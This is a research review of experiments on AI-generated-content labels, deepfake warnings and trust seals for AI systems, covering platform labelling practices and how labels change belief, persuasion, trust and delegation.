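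These figures may be too reassuring when creators are trying to deceive, because the 33% is an average over those who disclose willingly and those who don't. If platforms label only 5% of deepfakes whose makers want to hide their origin, and such deepfakes are half of all posts in a set, then an unlabelled post still has a 49% chance of being a deepfake. In that case, a missing label is almost no evidence that a post is real.

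The presence of a label is much stronger evidence than its absence, although false labels can weaken it. If platforms also labelled 1% of authentic posts, a labelled post would be a deepfake 97% of the time in the set where half the posts are deepfakes, but only about 80% of the time when 11% are. The true rate of false labels is unknown. Rijsbosch and colleagues could not measure it because they uploaded only AI content and no authentic photographs.

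### How platforms changed their labels

Meta began marking content "Made with AI" in May 2024, but changed the label to "AI Info" after photographers complained that it was appearing on real photographs. According to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024), several Photoshop tools triggered the original label even when AI had left 99% of the picture untouched.

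Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" in July 2024. It explained in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* that small AI edits were triggering a label that surprised many creators. The metadata was often correct, since the photographers had used an AI tool, but "Made with AI" implied that AI had done much more.

The label "AI info" is accurate for both retouched and fabricated photographs, so it doesn't tell viewers which kind they are seeing. Meta later moved the information about AI edits to a menu and kept the label on posts for content created with AI, according to its help page. This spares photographers a misleading label, but a real photograph with one important detail changed by AI may also have no visible label.

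Platforms also need a way to correct mistaken labels. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied the mid-2025 policies of 40 platforms and found that only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal when their own work had been labelled as AI.

In May 2026, YouTube began detecting realistic AI video automatically and letting creators change labels they think are wrong. Creators can't change the labels on some videos, including those made with YouTube's own AI tools and those whose C2PA metadata shows they are fully AI-generated (YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*). Letting creators change labels limits the harm from false detections, but it also lets a dishonest creator remove a correct label if the file has no such metadata. YouTube also moved the labels for realistic AI video, which now appear over the video on Shorts and directly below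 the player on longer videos. Labels for cartoons and slight edits stay in the description.

On 2 December 2026, Meta announced that creators must label realistic AI images as well as video and audio, and that it would limit the reach of unlabelled posts it detects. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that creators can restore a post's reach by disclosing the use of AI or asking for a review. If an account repeatedly breaks the rule, Meta will stop recommending it to new people.

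The penalty makes concealment riskier for creators who depend on Meta's recommendations. But Meta can limit only the content it detects, so creators who remove the metadata and avoid detection keep their reach and still appear authentic.

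## Survey experiments on whether AI labels change belief

Platforms leave many deepfakes unlabelled, so it is hard to learn from ordinary feeds how a label affects the people who see it. In a survey experiment, researchers add the label to posts, show the same posts without it to a randomly chosen control group, and compare the two groups' answers.

Researchers have used survey experiments to measure three outcomes. Some asked whether people believed a labelled image or headline. Others tested whether a label stopped a message or video from changing people's minds. A few checked whether labels on some posts made people more willing to believe the rest. A label can succeed on one outcome and fail on another.

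### Belief in labelled images

In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues compared process labels with harm labels. They ran two experiments in late 2023 with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading. The control group saw no label, and everyone else saw a small banner under the image, whose wording varied. Participants said how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

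On average, labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. The table shows some of the individual labels.

| Label | Experiment | Change in belief (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | 1 | −0.14 | −0.24 to −0.03 |
| "False" | 1 | −0.23 | −0.33 to −0.12 |
| "Manipulated" | 1 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.16 |
| Altered, and could mislead | 2 | −0.28 | −0.38 to −0.18 |
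| AI-generated, and could mislead | 2 | −0.34 | −0.44 to −0.24 |

The plain "AI-generated" label, which is close to what several large platforms use, had the smallest effect in the first experiment. The difference was 0.14, which means that a random person who saw no label would believe the post more than a random person who saw this label about 54% of the time. "Manipulated" lowered belief significantly more than "AI-generated" did, but the difference between "AI-generated" and "False" could have been chance. Labels that combined a process message with a harm message had large effects, though Wittenberg and colleagues found no sign that either message strengthened the other's effect.

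The "AI-generated" label had no detectable effect on whether people said they would share the post (−0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and −0.07 in the second). People share posts partly because they find them funny or relevant to their friends, so believing a post slightly less may not change whether they share it. The label also doesn't specify an action, which makes a change in behaviour less likely under Cranor's framework.

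Participants said that every label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, even the labels that described only how it was made. In this experiment, they would have been right to infer from a label that an image was misleading, because every image was. Feeds also contain AI images that illustrate true stories, and the experiment didn't test how labels would affect people's judgments of those.

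### True headlines lose credibility too

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. They put an "AI-generated" label on true and false headlines, some written by people and some by AI. The label lowered the headlines' perceived accuracy and participants' willingness to share them in all these cases. Its effect was a third the size of a "false" label's. Participants assumed that an AI had written the whole headline with no human supervision, which seems to be why they rated labeled headlines lower.

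If a label lowers belief in true and false headlines equally, readers become more doubtful without getting better at telling them apart. Suppose people believe 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, and a label lowers both figures by five percentage points. If half of the labelled headlines are true, people judge 65% of them correctly with or without the label. If 80% are true, the label lowers the share of correct judgments from 68% to 65%. Whether the label helps or harms readers therefore depends on how much of the labelled content is false.

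Many of these studies recruit people who sign up for online surveys, and such people may know more about AI than others do. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt avoided this problem in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) by using a panel that recruits from randomly selected British addresses. In mid-2024, 3,861 adults read an article about universal basic income, formatted to look like a BBC News page. Half saw a version that ended with an "AI" icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated the report.

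The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. Interest in learning more about the policy fell by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. The label had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on general concern about misinformation.

Wang and colleagues also gave half of the participants a short explanation of generative AI before the article. They expected the explanation to make the label lower perceived accuracy further, but it reduced the label's effect. Based on the published averages, the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. At the time, 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure. If unfamiliarity caused part of the effect, the effect may have shrunk since then, and experiments from 2023 and 2024 may show a larger effect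 than the same label would have now.

### Labels on persuasive messages

People can rate a message as less accurate and still be persuaded by it, so to measure persuasion directly, researchers have to record people's opinions before and after they read the message. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Participants rated their support for one of four policies from 0 to 100, read an AI-written message in favour of it, and rated it again. The policies included research into geoengineering and letting colleges pay student athletes, subjects on which few people have firm views.

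In an experiment described in a 2025 preprint, Gallegos and colleagues told a third of the participants that the message they read came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", told another third that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about its author. The text was otherwise identical. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the messages in June 2024, and the researchers corrected its factual errors by hand.

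On average, the messages raised support by 9.7 points. Support after reading was 0.1 points higher with the AI label than with no label, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +2.0. The interval excludes a fall of more than 1.7 points, which is about 18% of the messages' average effect. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or on whether they would share it.

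Of the people who saw the AI label, 95% accepted that an AI was the author, so this null result is much more informative than one from a label that people may have overlooked. The comparison with the human label allows for a larger effect. Support was 1.0 points lower with the AI label than with the human label (−2.9 to +0.8), and 1.8 points lower (−3.7 to +0.1) when Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who hadn't believed the label they saw. Among older people, support was significantly lower with the AI label, by 3.1 points. But if only AI content has to be labeled, the relevant comparison is between the AI label and no label.

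The word "expert" may have offset some of the distrust that a plain "AI-generated" label would cause, which could explain why people in this experiment, unlike Wang's readers, didn't rate the message as less accurate. Earlier research is divided. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of the evidence, describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one, and other research in which disclosure made almost no difference to messages tailored to the reader's personality. However, people's ratings of how persuasive an argument is don't measure whether it changed their own opinion.

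A label might reasonably matter less for an argument than for a picture. A photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded it, so learning that an AI made the image removes most of its value as evidence. Readers can assess an argument for importing cheaper drugs without knowing who wrote it. The facts were right in this experiment, so a reader who was persuaded despite the label didn't make a mistake. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a label would change the effect of an AI-written message full of invented statistics.

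Wang's survey found no effect of the label on support for basic income, but this is weaker evidence about persuasion. Every participant read the article and nobody rated the policy beforehand, so the survey can't show whether the article changed anyone's support. If it didn't, there was no persuasion for the label to reduce.

### Warnings on deepfake videos

Whether to believe a videotaped confession, by contrast, depends almost entirely on whether the recording is real. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made their own deepfakes so that nobody could have seen them before. In two experiments, a fictional local official appeared to admit taking a bribe, and in a third, a fictional vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat. Before the video, some participants read a warning that it had been "identified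 and flagged" as a deepfake. In the second experiment, others read only a generic warning that deepfake videos exist.

The researchers then asked whether the person was guilty and why. The table gives the share who said yes and cited the video.

| | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, real video | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
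| Eating meat, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Eating meat, real video | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

In a control group for the bribery video, background noise covered the incriminating words, and 10.4% of viewers judged the official guilty anyway. Relative to that baseline, the specific warning removed about half of the deepfake's influence in the second experiment, a much larger effect than labels had on belief in the image studies. About half of the warned viewers still judged the person guilty from the video. The groups were small. The 47.1% figure is based on 34 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 64%.

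Some viewers didn't accept the warning. In the third experiment, only 60% of those who read it before watching the deepfake said they thought the video was fake. But this explains only part of the result, because 45% to 54% of the people who read a warning and thought the video was fake still used it to conclude that the person was guilty. Psychologists have similarly found that corrected news stories often continue to influence people who accept the correction.

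The fictional setting is another possible explanation, which Clark and Lewandowsky accept they can't rule out. Participants knew almost nothing about the official except that he appeared to confess, and they may have treated the confession as true within the story. People who see a deepfake of a real politician usually know other things about that politician and can look for more.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026), by Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, describes a similar but larger experiment. Its 1,250 British participants read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake video of a witness accusing a politician of being the driver. The warning went further than a process label by adding that the content was "likely to be false". It lowered the guilt score by roughly 0.76 standard deviations, conventionally a medium to large effect,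 but the score was still higher than in a control group that saw no video.

Part of the remaining gap may come from the scoring. The researchers combined three ratings with a coding of what participants wrote about the accident. Participants who wrote that a politician had been accused but that nobody could confirm it got a middling score, while those in the control group, who had never heard the accusation, got the lowest score for not mentioning it. A completely sceptical viewer would therefore have scored as slightly influenced by the video.

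*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they targeted, even among viewers who suspected a fake. Fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

A warning can also reduce belief in genuine recordings. For the real video, the specific warning cut the share of participants who judged the official guilty from 89.7% to 65.8%, so a guilty person could benefit from a false deepfake label. The generic warning didn't make people more likely to think that either video was fake, yet it lowered their ratings of guilt for both. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against generic warnings for this reason.

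### Unlabelled images and the implied authenticity effect

Viewers might also assume an unlabelled post is authentic because they expect a platform to label any AI image. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) tested this in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* with 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each participant saw 12 imitation Instagram posts, mostly about politics. Six had real news photographs, and six had images made or altered with AI. After each post, participants rated whether the event in the picture had taken place.

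A control group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images carried a label headed either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". On a scale from 0 to 100, the "AI-generated" label lowered perceived authenticity by 9.1 points and the "Misleading" label by 9.3, or about 0.27 standard deviations each. This similarity is weak evidence about how process and harm labels compare in general, because the text under "Misleading" also disclosed that the post contained AI-generated media.

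People who had seen labels rated the *unlabelled* images 1.9 points higher than the control group did (95% interval 0.6 to 3.1). This implied authenticity effect was about a fifth the size of the direct effect. The increase was 2.4 points for real photographs, where more belief is an improvement, and 1.1 points for unlabelled AI images. The increase for AI images was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to show that the two increases differ.

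The increase may even have been too small. Six of the 12 images involved AI, and the researchers labelled three of those, so only three of the nine unlabelled images involved AI. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, someone who knew this should have raised their belief in an unlabelled image by about 17 points, all else being equal. The participants, who didn't know how many AI images had labels, raised theirs by about two points.

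The danger arises when platforms label only a small share of AI images. Labelling then has two opposite effects on belief in AI images as a whole: it falls for those with a label and rises for those without. As an illustration, suppose that both effects carried over unchanged from the experiment to a platform:

change in average belief in AI images = (1 − coverage) × 1.9 − coverage × 9.1

The average change in belief in AI images is zero when coverage is 1.9 / (1.9 + 9.1), or about 17%. Below that, labelling would make people believe AI images slightly more on average. If we use the 1.1-point increase for AI images alone, the break-even coverage falls to about 11%. The two ends of the interval for the 1.9-point increase give break-even coverage of 6% and 25%.

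| Share of AI images labelled | Change in average belief, with a 1.9-point spillover | Change in average belief, with a 1.1-point spillover |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +1.4 points | +0.6 points |
| 33% | −1.7 points | −2.3 points |
| 61% | −4.8 points | −5.1 points |
| 90% | −8.0 points | −8.1 points |

Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on 33% of deepfakes. That rate is above the break-even point, but it achieves only about a fifth to a quarter of the reduction that labelling every deepfake would. The rate may well be below the break-even point for deepfakes whose makers try to avoid labels.

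The assumption that both effects would carry over unchanged is probably wrong. Someone who rarely sees a label has less reason to think a platform is checking, so the spillover may shrink at low coverage and grow as labels become common. The calculation also counts every AI image equally and leaves out real photographs, which gained credibility in the experiment. Labels could therefore help people tell real images from AI ones even when coverage is below the break-even point.

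Researchers had found the same kind of spillover earlier in work on fact-checking. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare their result with a 2020 study by Gordon Pennycook's team, in which warnings on some false headlines increased people's belief in the headlines without warnings. That spillover was about a third the size of the warning's direct effect. Altay and Gilardi found no spillover from AI labels on headlines, so it may be stronger for pictures or too small for some experiments to detect.

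### Reading "AI-generated" as "false"

Testing whether labels help people judge truth requires true and false claims paired with both real photographs and AI images. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each person judged 24 posts, six for each pairing of a real photograph or AI image with a true or false claim. One group saw no labels, and another saw a correct label on every AI image. For the last group, a third of the posts were mislabeled, with labels on real photographs or no labels on AI images.

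The researchers considered three ways labels might work. Labels might make people think harder about every post, or only about the labeled ones. In either case, judgments should become more accurate. Or people might treat a label as a sign that a claim is false and its absence as a sign that it is true. Comparisons of the two groups that saw labels with the one that didn't fit this last explanation best.

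| Image and claim | Effect of labels on correct judgments |
|---|---|
| AI image, false claim | More |
| AI image, true claim | Fewer |
| Real photograph, false claim | Fewer |
| Real photograph, true claim | No detectable change |

People correctly rejected the false claims with AI images slightly more often when the image had a label (84.9% of the time) than when it didn't (82.1%). Overall, though, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured this with d′, a statistic that is zero for someone who is guessing. It was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, equivalent to about 59% and 58% correct for someone with no leaning towards either answer. The difference was only just statistically significant.

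The experiment paired AI images with true and false claims equally often, so the label gave no information about whether a claim was true, and a well-informed participant would have ignored it. On a platform where AI images accompany false claims more often than true ones, judging claims by the label would be partly justified. It would still make people more vulnerable to misinformation made without AI, such as a real photograph of one war with a caption about another, because it would carry no AI label.

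Altay and Gilardi's participants didn't equate "AI-generated" with "false", but they could still have regarded the label as a reason for doubt. An effect a third the size of a "false" label's, or a rise of about three percentage points in correct rejections, is what we might expect from a weak hint.

When the researchers left labels off some of the AI images, people believed both true and false claims with AI images more than the group with correct labels did. Even in the group where every label was correct, 67% thought they had noticed AI images without one, compared with 72% in the group where some were missing. So people relied on labels they suspected were incomplete, another case in which reliance did not match trust. Despite these doubts, 76% of participants who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

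### Why an accuracy question makes labels more effective

A survey question such as "Did the event shown in the image above actually take place?" gives people a reason to check whether a picture is real, which they have little reason to do when scrolling through a feed. They have to look for evidence to answer it, and researchers have usually removed most of the evidence other than the label. Pawelczyk and colleagues blurred the account names and left out likes and comments, so a label was one of the few clues available.

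Repetition strengthens this effect. After the first post, participants know what they will be asked and can look for clues before the question appears. Seeing posts with and without labels in quick succession also makes the labels stand out. Höltervennhoff's participants had even more help because the instructions told them to identify false claims and explained what the labels meant.

Wittenberg and colleagues' design directed less attention to the label. Participants saw a single post, and the questions about belief came after the unrelated task. Some later said they hadn't noticed the label at first. The "AI-generated" label in their first experiment lowered belief by about half as much as in the German experiment (0.14 standard deviations compared with 0.27). Weaker attention may partly explain this, but the two experiments also differed in country, year and images.

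For example, if a label lowers belief by 0.27 standard deviations among people who notice it, and a quarter of people scrolling past the post notice it, the average effect is about 0.07 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small reliably would take about 3,200 people in each group, more than most of these experiments had.

### Wording, icons and provenance marks

The wording of a label affects what people infer from it. In earlier research that Höltervennhoff and colleagues review, people correctly connected "AI generated" with content made by AI, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to imply an intention to mislead. This may explain why "Manipulated" lowered belief more in Wittenberg's first experiment. It also makes "manipulated" a bad label for a harmless AI illustration. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also describe a study that compared ten label designs. All ten led people to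 think that someone had made or edited the content with AI, but people trusted some designs more than others.

People have to know what an icon means when it appears without text, which may explain why adding text made the EU's icons easier to recognise in user testing. But someone who recognises the icon may still conclude that the labelled post is false.

People can also misread provenance marks. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Feng and colleagues on marks similar to C2PA's Content Credentials, in which participants confused the credibility of the media with that of its provenance record. Many people made a similar mistake when they took a padlock to mean that a site was honest.

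Before their survey, Höltervennhoff and colleagues held five online discussion groups with 18 people and found that provenance data was still unfamiliar in early 2025. When asked how a platform might identify AI images, many participants suggested detection software, and only a few mentioned metadata. After the researchers explained the options, many preferred metadata because it doesn't depend on honest users or an AI detector. Some were surprised by how easy it is to remove.

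Labeling authentic content might reduce the implied authenticity effect. In Pennycook's research, adding a "Verified" label to some headlines removed the extra belief people had given to unlabeled headlines, presumably because a missing label no longer suggested that someone had checked the headline. Pawelczyk and colleagues propose testing a "human-made" label on images in the same way. YouTube already displays "Captured with a camera" in a video's description when C2PA metadata supports it. If viewers learned to expect this label, they might become more suspicious of AI videos without it, but also of genuine footage from cameras and phones that don't record the metadata.

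## Experiments with certification seals for AI systems

A certification seal covers a whole AI system, whereas an "AI-generated" label applies to one post. People often see the seal before they have used the system, so researchers have mostly asked whether it makes people more willing to trust and use the system. Two teams found that seals raised trust, and two others found almost no effect.

### Studies in which seals raised trust

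Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 Swiss adults about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss seal for which auditors check 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Each survey participant picked one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as screening job applicants. They rated both uses from 0 to 100, read about the seal, and rated them again as if the systems had earned it.

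| | Without seal | With seal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.6 |

People trusted certified AI for high-stakes decisions less than uncertified AI for low-stakes ones. The researchers report effect sizes of 0.27 to 0.51, but they divided the average change by how much the changes varied between people. Dividing by the spread of the original ratings, which is closer to Cohen's d, gives 0.18 to 0.30.

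The survey had no control group that rated the systems twice without a seal. Between the two ratings, 71% of participants also said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if it had a label. Part of the increase may come from these participants giving a higher second rating to be consistent with that answer.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by showing the seal to some people and not to others. In their first two studies, participants imagined applying for a job through MyJob, a fictional AI that decides who gets an interview. The seal raised their stated willingness to use such systems by 1.10 points on a seven-point scale in the first study (128 people) and by 2.21 points in the second (232 people). The seal and the scenario were the same, and the gap is too large to put down to chance. Both samples came from social media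 and direct messages, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the researchers didn't measure.

The third study is better evidence, because its 846 participants roughly matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. On the same seven-point scale, people who saw the seal rated the system's competence at 5.06 on average, compared with 4.27 for those who didn't (a difference of about 0.65 standard deviations). Average willingness to use the system was 4.04 with the seal, which is roughly neutral, and 3.40 without it, which is slightly unwilling (a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations). The seal had about the same effect for MyJob as for a fictional AI that recommended music, whereas Scharowski's survey had found a larger effect when the stakes were high.

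The seal also raised agreement with statements about the system's good intentions, such as "MyJob cares about my well-being", at least as much as it raised ratings of competence. An audit is little evidence of such intentions, so people may have taken the seal as a sign of general approval without thinking about what the auditors had checked. In the second study, a seal that also named seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust more than the plain one did, although participants could not check whether MyJob followed any of them.

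The comparison in the third study probably overstates the effect a seal would have in a shop or an app store. De Almeida and colleagues told everyone that some AI systems had earned a certification label, and then told the control group that theirs had not. The difference between the groups therefore includes any penalty for lacking a seal, and few people would notice a missing seal if nobody pointed it out.

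### Studies in which seals did not raise trust

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online experiment in which seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems. Seals did increase trust among people who trusted the institution that issued them. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood these seals least.

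Wischnewski also worked on the robo-advisor experiment by Tausch and colleagues, which measured a decision as well as an opinion. They asked 520 people in an online panel based in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it to let an adviser invest. (The abstract gives €10,000 at one point, but the instructions and the results all use €100,000.) Participants were randomly assigned one of four advisers:

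- an AI called FinBot, with no information about its quality;
- FinBot with a certificate from TÜV, an organisation that Germans know for its car inspections;
- FinBot with a formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof that it would respect a client's stated preferences for any possible input;
- a certified human adviser called Holger Müller.

| | No assurance | Certified | Verified | Human |
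|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Dependability (1 to 7) | 4.43 | 4.45 | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Feeling of knowing how the adviser works (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

The three AI advisers differed significantly only in how well people felt they understood the adviser. Verification raised this feeling even though the researchers had barely explained what verification involves.

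The null result for trust is fairly informative. The 95% interval for the certificate's effect, calculated from the published averages, runs from about −0.31 to +0.11 points, which excludes any increase larger than about 0.13 standard deviations. The British study found an increase five times that size, at 0.65. The result for money is much less precise. People gave the verified FinBot about €4,300 more on average than the one without assurance, with an interval from roughly −€3,300 to +€11,900. The medians differed by €15,000, which Tausch and colleagues highlight, but many people chose round numbers such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few different choices could move a median a long way. A second test, which compared the ranking of investments instead of their averages, also found no significant difference.

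The inheritance was hypothetical, and participants received the same small payment whatever they chose, so they lost no money by deciding carelessly. People with a real inheritance might examine a certificate more closely, or they might ignore FinBot and ask someone they know.

### Why the results differ

One proposed explanation for the conflicting results is a "trust tipping point", which Wischnewski's team took from earlier research on website seals. A seal would help a system that people distrust but add nothing once their trust has passed a certain level. The published averages don't support this explanation. FinBot's trust score without any assurance was 54% of the way up its scale. MyJob and the music recommender in the British study averaged almost the same point on the competence scale without a seal, and the seal raised that score considerably. In the Swiss survey, trust also increased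 for low-stakes uses that had started at 67 out of 100.

The wording of the seals is a more likely cause of the difference. The British participants read that a certified system "meets established criteria to be considered trustworthy", and the researchers then asked them how trustworthy it was. Participants who saw the certified FinBot read that TÜV had checked its standards and processes, followed by a warning that this "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". The warning was accurate, since most audits of this kind can't promise correct answers, but it removed the main reason to trust the system more. If the wording explains the difference, seals work best when their limits aren't mentioned. Researchers could test this by showing the warning to a random half of participants.

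Participants also had different amounts of other information. MyJob's applicants had little more than a short description of the system, so the seal was one of the few things they could base a rating on. FinBot's clients saw a bank's website, answered questions about their finances and looked through a proposed portfolio before deciding. A real customer would have at least as much information as FinBot's clients, along with reviews, prices and friends' opinions.

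Trust in the issuer is harder to assess because researchers can't randomly assign people to trust an institution, and people who trust certifiers may also be more inclined to believe a company that displays their seal. TÜV is about as familiar as any inspector a German study could use, yet its certificate had no detectable effect on trust in FinBot, so familiarity may not be enough. The people Scharowski's team interviewed wanted the certifier to have no financial ties to the companies it approved, and Edelman's study of web seals suggests that this concern is justified.

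*Why So Skeptical?*, an online experiment with 757 participants on website seals, found that scepticism about a seal made people mistrust the company displaying it and feel less protected. A seal could therefore reassure some people and put off others, even if its average effect is near zero.

### Seals and experience

After FinBot's clients chose how much to invest, Tausch and colleagues told a random half that their adviser had gained 10% a year over five imaginary years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. They told both groups that market conditions were partly responsible. Trust was still 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss. Dependability ratings were 4.91 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss.

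People therefore reacted strongly to one investment result, which depended partly on luck, and hardly at all to a mathematical proof that the adviser would follow their instructions. The very large effect of performance news in the same imaginary setting makes it less likely that participants weren't paying attention. But the proof didn't promise good returns, so a client who cared only about making money could reasonably give it little weight. Five years of returns are also weak evidence about an adviser's skill, though.

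Tausch and colleagues expected a certified or verified adviser to lose more trust than an ordinary one after a loss, because clients would feel let down, but they found no clear sign of this. A later experiment, in which people worked with AI systems that turned out to be reliable or unreliable, did find this effect. Certification raised trust and made people less vigilant before they used the system. Afterwards, the system's reliability was the strongest predictor of both trust and vigilance, and certification no longer had a direct effect on either. Certification also led people to accept correct advice from an unreliable system more often. This reduces underreliance, but people who accept more of a system's correct advice may also accept more of its mistakes.

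Most seals don't report how often the system is right, which users learn from experience. Only 55% of the Swiss participants thought the Digital Trust Label addressed their concerns about AI. One interviewee suggested adding a criterion that the AI had been correct 99% of the time, "rather than 80%", and others worried that a seal without accuracy figures could lead to blind trust. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of AI labels, one interviewee distinguished trust in AI in general from trust in a label that reports a model's performance. Another thought that most people don't care about understanding the system properly.

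### Choosing between good and bad systems

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) used a small market to test whether people would use a seal or label that reported performance to choose between AI systems. The 330 participants judged whether pictures of skin showed cancer, whether a bank should approve a loan, and whether hotel reviews were genuine. In each of the ten rounds per task, they could answer for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned £0.10 for each correct answer. After each round, they learned whether the answer was right, then saw ten new systems.

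Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were "lemons", the economists' term for bad products whose faults are hidden. The researchers didn't tell participants how many lemons there were, but said that the share would stay the same throughout.

Under *no disclosure*, participants saw only the systems' names. Under *partial disclosure*, they also saw an accuracy score from a simulated test. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the lemons, which then failed in use. *Full disclosure* added a second score for the quality of the system's training data, which exposed the lemons that had scored high on accuracy. Erlei and colleagues tested full disclosure only with nine lemons and on only 30 people.

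The next table shows how often a delegated decision would be right if people made the best use of the information they had. With no disclosure they could only pick at random, and with partial disclosure they should pick any system with a high score. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time when deciding by themselves.

| Lemons among the ten systems | No disclosure | Partial disclosure | Full disclosure |
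|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% | Not tested |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | Not tested |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% | 90% |

With six lemons, partial disclosure should lead people to use an AI instead of answering alone. With nine lemons and without full disclosure, nobody should use an AI, because a coin toss would be right more often.

Participants did not behave this way. Partial disclosure had no detectable effect on how often they delegated, whatever the number of lemons. Across the no-disclosure and partial-disclosure groups combined, participants delegated about 60% of decisions when there were three lemons, 48% with six and 33% with nine. They adjusted in the right direction but too little. Their estimates of the number of lemons hardly improved over 30 rounds, even though they saw the result of every decision.

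The accuracy score did change which systems people chose. With three lemons, it cut the odds that a delegated decision went to a lemon by about 90%. With six or nine, it cut them by 55% to 60%. As a result, people who saw the score got about 1.2 more answers right out of ten when there were three lemons, and about 0.8 more when there were six. The gain with nine lemons was too small to distinguish from zero, since three of the four systems with high scores were still lemons.

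Under full disclosure, participants almost always avoided the lemons when they delegated, and got about three more answers right out of ten than people with no disclosure. But they delegated only 58% of decisions, although they could identify a system with 90% accuracy. As a result, they earned 147 fewer coins than the roughly 810 they could have expected from delegating every time. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have overrated their own judgment, wanted to stay in control or continued to distrust AI. Participants may also have found the tasks more interesting than clicking "delegate" 30 times.

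These results are stronger evidence than ratings of imaginary systems because they concern behaviour with small but real payments. They suggest that information about quality helps people decide *which* AI to use more than *whether* to use one. The trust studies couldn't detect this benefit because they showed a single system with or without a seal. But the market was unusually easy to understand. A tutorial explained the scores, participants had to pass a test on it, and a low score was never wrong. Companies that choose which test results to publish would give users much less reliable information.

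### Graded labels

A yes-or-no seal doesn't show how far a product exceeds the threshold, and a missing seal could mean that the product failed or that nobody applied for one. Some researchers therefore recommend graded labels like the Nutri-Score on European food, which rates products from good to bad. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested a traffic-light label on 100 people from Germany and Austria. Green, yellow and red showed how well a product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. Each person rated 16 invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a label and some without.

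Trust, acceptance and intention to use increased with the grade, and people said they would pay more for products with better grades. The grade did not affect how they later rated the products' invented brands. Advertising slogans had no effect on trust even for unlabelled products, so the experiment couldn't show whether a label protects people from advertising.

The effect of the grades on trust is not surprising, because Pfeuffer had told participants that red meant low trustworthiness before asking how much they trusted a product marked red. Each person also saw all three colours within a few minutes, which makes the contrast hard to miss. The experiment shows that people understood the scale and answered accordingly, but not that they would pass over a cheaper fridge with a yellow light.

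People trusted unlabelled products about as much as products with a yellow label. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer's earlier experiment on labels for data security and privacy, had the same result. People seem to assume that a product is average when they have no information about it.

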